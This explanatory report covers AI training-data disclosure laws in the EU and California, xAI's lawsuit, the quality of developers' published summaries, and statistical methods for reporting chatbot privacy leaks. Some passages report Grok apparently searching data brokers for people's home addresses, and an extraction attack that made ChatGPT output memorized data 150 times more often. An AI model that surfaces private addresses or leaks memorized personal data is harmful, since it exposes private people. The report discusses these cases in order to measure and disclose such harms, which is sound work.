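- whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
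- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's question about personal information is more direct than anything in the EU template. But a developer that trains on a large part of the web will almost always have to answer yes, so the answer doesn't help anyone choose between chatbots. A yes could also mean that the data contains anything from a few authors' names to millions of private messages.

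AB 2013 exempts some security, aviation and defense systems. It sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably use its Unfair Competition Law against a company that didn't comply. Conventus Law points out that AB 2013 also doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires and has no provision on trade secrets.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and taking its property by making it reveal trade secrets. It also considers the law too vague.

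On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection than most other speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Loring (2026) stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on November 18. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law still applies to xAI. Even a decision in xAI's favor would only give it temporary relief, because the appeal concerns the refused injunction.

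### What the published summaries tell a person

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model's release. OpenAI answered no to the template's question about whether it trained the model on users' interactions with "the AI model". It answered yes to the next question, about its other products and services, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

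The first answer may be true, since a model that isn't out yet has hardly any users. But someone who stopped reading there would wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-6 Astra on conversations. In the second answer, OpenAI says only that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", subject to users' settings and opt-outs. A ChatGPT user who left training switched on can learn that her chats were eligible, but not whether OpenAI used them. If a friend pasted her medical letter into his own chat, she can't learn anything about that.

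The summary is even less helpful to someone whose details are on a web page. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in dated versions, and doesn't say which versions it used. Suppose Fernando, the Spanish engineer who got calls meant for businesses, found an old page that listed his number under a shop's name. He couldn't check whether the versions OpenAI used contained that page. Even if he could, a match wouldn't prove that the number reached the model, because OpenAI also uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information".

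OpenAI also didn't list the domains it had crawled, although the template asks for them. It gave categories instead, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab, found that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled.

A complete answer would help some people more than others, because the list ranks domains by how much content the developer took from them. If a crawler visited 10 million domains, the list would contain the top million. A people-search site with millions of records would probably be on it, but a local club's site with one member's phone number probably wouldn't.

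The dates in OpenAI's documents for the two laws are also hard to reconcile. The EU summary gives a crawling period that starts around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Popular AI reports that the California summary gives a start date of around 2018 for data collection. The earlier date may reflect pages that somebody else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain it, so someone who deleted a page in 2014 can't tell whether OpenAI might have a copy.

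The California summaries are no more specific. OpenAI's covers its systems together and groups their data into broad categories, including information from users. PYMNTS compared Anthropic's summary with another company's and found that neither named any datasets. Both listed data from users, subject to opt-outs. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston says he thinks Claude wrote Anthropic's summary, judging by its headings and bullet points. Style is weak evidence, and an employee may have checked the text. If Claude did write it, a person would have had to supply the facts, because a model can't reliably report what it was trained on.

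Microsoft's data summary for Phi-4, a small open model, left out the section on user data. Where it should have explained whether Microsoft had used public data, it stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, gave it a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest grades of the five documents they assessed. However, they weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as the legally required summary.

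### Whether the threat of fines has worked

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from six leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus the Phi-4 document. By August 7, days after enforcement began, the Dublin group had found 39 summaries. Its tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before the AI Office could impose fines and more than seven months after the model came out.

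Some of this growth comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines persuaded large companies to publish. The threat has done less to improve the summaries' quality. The tracker gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. It also lists 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that seem to need a summary but for which the group couldn't find one.

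These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns. Bria AI, which makes image generators, got an A for usefulness in the first study even though it trains only on licensed data, about which the template calls for very little information. The method also treats optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

### Trade secrets and vague answers

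The main argument for these laws is that, without them, companies would decide what people can know about their products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarizes a brief supporting California, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The European Commission says a summary can make it easier for people to use their data protection rights. For example, it could show someone which company to ask for a copy of their data.

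xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could tell competitors what data to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source that other companies have overlooked. It is much less plausible for the question about personal information, because a competitor learns nothing useful from a yes. California also argues that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page on the case by the advocacy group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company's choice of sources can be valuable and secret even if every source belongs to someone else, just as a customer list can be. But the people whose data and work were used do have a stronger claim than a competitor to know what the sources were.

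California defends AB 2013 partly by saying it requires only high-level descriptions. This answers the trade-secret argument well but concedes much of the complaint about vagueness. If developers can comply by writing "publicly available information" and "data from users", they will reveal few secrets, and the public will learn little that it couldn't have guessed.

### What a list of sources can't predict

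According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), both laws came about partly because academics promoted data disclosures as "nutrition facts for AI". The comparison is a little misleading because the same training data can produce models with very different risks, whereas a spoonful of sugar has much the same effect whichever company puts it in a drink.

Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2, so the lists of sources for the two models could be identical. But only VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on memorization, and it made more false claims than Gemma 2 in tests. The EU template doesn't cover differential privacy or how often documents were repeated. OpenAI mentions deduplication in its summary but not how thorough it was.

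The summaries reveal even less about why a model produces falsehoods. Whether a model guesses or abstains when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned depends largely on its post-training, and a list of websites doesn't show which behavior the developer rewarded.

The EU summary also doesn't have to cover text that a system retrieves while answering. The Commission acknowledges that such text can strongly influence the output, but it left disclosure voluntary because the law refers to "training". A summary for Grok could therefore meet every requirement and still omit the data brokers' pages that Grok apparently searched for people's home addresses. The same applies to the pages behind Google's false claims about the Munich publishers.

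More precise lists would still help researchers. If developers named their Common Crawl versions, researchers could compare a model's output with the right archive instead of guessing which pages a company had used, as Nasr and colleagues had to. That would make it easier to tell a memorized phone number from an invented one. Domain lists could also show whether a developer had collected pages from the Pravda network, though they would miss copies on other sites.

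## What documentation can reasonably disclose

Developers could help people predict how often a chatbot will leak a phone number or invent a crime, but they would need to publish more than a list of data sources. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024), published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, sets out principles for documenting datasets, models and AI systems, and argues that this documentation should be mandatory. It lists misinformation and leaks of private information among the harms AI systems can cause, intentionally or not.

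### Four principles and their conflicts

CLeAR stands for four qualities that documentation should have:

- Comparable: it follows a standard format, so readers can compare one system with another.
- Legible: its intended audience can understand it, including what the developer doesn't know.
- Actionable: it has enough detail for readers to make a decision.
- Robust: the developer keeps it up to date.

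These principles often conflict. Dataset Nutrition Labels use the same questions for every dataset, so some answers are irrelevant. IBM's FactSheets let developers write their own questions, which makes the results harder to compare. Keeping documents current also takes staff time. Hugging Face found that the sections of a model card on bias, risks and limitations were the most useful but the hardest and slowest to write, which may help explain why so many developers copy them.

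In documenting privacy leaks, the main conflict is between giving useful detail and protecting privacy, security and trade secrets. A document detailed enough to show exactly what a model has memorized would itself be a leak. Chmielinski and colleagues give the example of the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. The institute publishes only a description of the database's fields and reviews each request for more information.

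The paper would let developers redact personal information, trade secrets and details that could help someone misuse a system, but regulators would ultimately decide what developers must publish. This is sensible for personal information, but the exception for trade secrets could become too broad. A company might argue that a high error rate is commercially sensitive because a rival could advertise a lower one. A better test is whether disclosure would let a rival copy something valuable, which publishing an error rate would not do.

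Some information can also be shared without making it public. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, suggests publishing some facts and giving sensitive ones only to trusted groups, including government.

### What to publish before release

Before release, a developer knows its data sources, how it tested the model and how often the model failed. For a leak test, readers need to know whose details the testers asked for, whether web search was on, how many times they repeated each question and what they counted as a leak. The developer should report the number of failures, the number of tests and the uncertainty in the failure rate.

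Companies seldom report exact figures for both harmful outcomes and tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine documents about leading models and found only one result that included both. The unit being counted also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt. Users would want to know the rate per response, which was between 0.24% and 1.2% if each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses.

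### What to publish after release

A company can report incidents, corrections and complaints only after it deploys a system. Complaint numbers are easy to misread because they may rise when a company makes its complaint form easier to find. They also exclude people who never learn what a chatbot said about them. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is. An AI company should likewise publish how many complaints it received, confirmed and fixed, rather than an error rate.

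Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, examined 13 model providers for a 2026 report and found that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents, while the rest had made limited progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that the standardized data needed to track privacy over time doesn't exist.

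### What to keep private

A developer shouldn't publish the names of people whose data its model memorized. Even without the data, the list would show attackers whom to ask the model about. It would also be incomplete, since a failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that the weights don't contain a detail. People who weren't on the list might wrongly feel safe. The developer can instead publish totals and answer individuals privately after checking their identity.

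Extraction methods are also dangerous to publish while they still work. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about theirs and waited 90 days before publishing it. A developer can disclose the general type of attack and its success rate and give the exact prompts only to auditors, though the public then has to trust the auditors.

Another reason to keep some test questions private is that developers could train their models to pass a public test. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep unpublished test sets.

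### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot 10,000 times and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For any large number of tests $n$ without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it for side effects that didn't occur in a trial.

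If the chatbot then gives 100 million answers, and real use resembles the tests, the clean result is compatible with up to 30,000 leaks, though the true number could be zero. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about 10,000 leaks, yet the developer would still have a 37% chance of seeing none in the test. Lowering the upper limit on the leak rate to one in a million would take about three million tests without a leak.

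Kaur rejects the conclusion that clean tests are nearly worthless, and the numbers support Kaur's view. If the chatbot leaked once in every 1,000 answers, fewer than one in 20,000 such tests would be clean. The test is good at ruling out common failures but not rare ones.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the developer asked about 1,000 people in ten different ways each. A model that has memorized someone's number may reveal it in response to several of those questions, so the results provide less information than questions about 10,000 people. A standard correction gives the effective number of tests as

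$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per person and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 tests count as about 5,300, and the limit rises to roughly 6 in 10,000. With $\rho = 1$, they count as only 1,000, and the limit is 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 leaks. Kaur cautions that using the corrected number in this way is only an approximation.

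Developers can learn more from the same questions by looking for near misses. A question with a 2% chance of causing a leak will usually look safe if the developer asks it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the probability of failure for each question and study how the highest probability grows with the number of questions $n$. They model it as

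$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the failure probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds, and $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose $Q$ is 0.03% for 100 questions and 1.8% for 1,000. The left side of the formula has then halved, from about 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, $Q$ will be about 14% for 10,000 questions and 37% for 100,000.

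Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They didn't test leaks of personal data, but the method seems well suited to memorized phone numbers, because a developer can directly calculate the probability that the model will produce a particular number. The test questions still need to resemble the ones users ask.

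### When real use differs from the tests

If every test question asked for a private person's contact details, but only one in 1,000 real questions does, only 100,000 of 100 million answers would be to such questions. The limit for those answers would be 30 leaks, not 30,000. The test would provide no limit for the other answers.

Other differences make the risk higher than the tests suggest. An attacker looks for a question that works and repeats it, rather than asking typical questions. The method Nasr and colleagues used on ChatGPT raised the rate of memorized output 150-fold. The same increase would raise a leak rate of 3 in 10,000 to 4.5%.

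Privacy test results for a chatbot that retrieves web pages can become outdated because the web keeps changing. If a data broker publishes someone's address the day after the test, the chatbot can find it without any change to the model, and the developer couldn't have included that page in the test.

Test results also become outdated when a company changes the product, for example by connecting the chatbot to a new search engine, rewriting its instructions or adding a share button. Even an up-to-date test of the model's answers can't detect a tracker that sends chat titles to an advertising company.

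Developers should give the date and version of each test and repeat the test after important changes. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can partly correct for unrepresentative questions, but not for changes over time.

### A model entry

Here is what an entry might look like for Marlow, a fictional chatbot with web search. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Topic | Marlow 3, updated November 30, 2026 |
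|---|---|
| Leak test | We asked for the phone numbers or home addresses of private individuals in our training data, with one question per person, in English. |
| Leaks without web search | Details in fewer than 10 training documents: 0 leaks for 10,000 people (true rate up to 0.03%). Details in 50 or more: 8 leaks for 1,000 people (0.8%, range 0.3% to 1.6%). |
| Leaks with web search | 14 leaks for 2,000 people (0.7%, range 0.4% to 1.2%). |
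| False statements about people | We asked "Who is…?" about 2,000 volunteers, who checked the answers. Marlow abstained 1,640 times, gave 240 answers without errors and gave 120 with at least one (6%, range 5% to 7.1%). Three falsely accused the person of a crime. |
| Not covered | Other languages, web pages published after our last test, and deliberate attacks. An outside auditor has our results on attacks. |
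| Since release on September 1 | 212 complaints about personal details, of which we confirmed 61 and fixed 58. These numbers don't show how common errors are. |
| Changes | We changed search providers on October 12 and repeated the web search test on October 15. The figure above is the new one. |
| Corrections | Anyone can ask us to block or correct a detail, even without an account. We reply within 14 days. |

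The entry reports rare and repeated details separately because an average would hide the difference between them, as it can with Gemma's memorization rates. Volunteers can check claims about themselves that no public source covers, although people who volunteer may not be typical. The entry omits personal details and any prompt that an attacker could use.

A generic warning, such as "Marlow can make mistakes. Check important information," is short, fits under every answer and never goes out of date. But it would be just as true of a chatbot that leaked someone's address in one answer out of ten as of one that did so in one out of a million. Nobody could use it to compare two products or show that a company's claim was false.

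### Whether people read and act on such information

The best direct test of a generic warning found no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The students changed their answer in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. However, they were already skeptical of the advice, which left little room for a warning to increase their skepticism. The study was also too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

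*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this trial and others and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information looked more promising. In one study covering three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably by making the answers easier to check.

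*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it had only 52 respondents and didn't measure whether they had noticed the disclaimer.

This evidence suggests that some facts from the entry belong in the chat window. When Marlow answers a question about a private individual, the user needs to know that a third of such answers in testing (120 of 360) contained an error. The entry's 6% figure is much less useful at that point because it is a share of all questions, including those Marlow declined to answer.

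Shorter documents may help too. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public evaluated an AI system using either a short card or a report. Participants found the card easier to digest, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions. Since participants received the documents, the study doesn't show how many would have looked for one themselves.

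Some professional buyers do read such documents. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a 23-question form that US local governments give to AI vendors. The study draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people. Of the forms, 21 contained no performance results. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Others had built their products on another company's model and couldn't answer questions about its training data. Officials could still use a vague answer as a starting point for better questions.

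### Whether documents shift responsibility to readers

One objection to AI documentation is that it lets companies pass their problems on to readers. Kuehnert and colleagues found that when sellers gave vague answers, the work of assessing the product fell back on agencies that often lacked the necessary information or expertise. An ordinary user is in an even worse position. NTIA compares inconsistent AI documents to dense privacy notices, which also burden the people they are supposed to inform.

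The objection is even stronger for leaks and false accusations, because the person harmed is often not the person reading the documentation. Fernando, for example, would still have received calls about mangoes if he had read every system card Google published.

Supporters can reply that documentation also helps people who never read it. Chmielinski and colleagues argue that it clarifies who is responsible for a system's behavior and helps people seek redress. If Marlow's developer reports a leak rate of 0.7% and an auditor measures 5%, the auditor has a specific claim to challenge. A regulator can check whether the company repeated its test in October. Someone like Fernando needs only the correction form, but a journalist or lawyer can use the rest.

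This reply works only if outsiders can check the numbers, and at present they often can't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 test results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

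Companies also have reasons to stay vague. Disclosure carries legal risk, and a company that reports a failure rate may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. Chmielinski and colleagues leave open how to reduce these financial and legal risks. Requiring every developer to report the same measurements would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but not the legal risk.

Regulators and courts partly determine whether documents shift responsibility, and they have given general warnings only limited weight. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. By the same reasoning, publishing an accurate error rate shouldn't excuse Marlow's developer from correcting a false accusation once someone has reported it.
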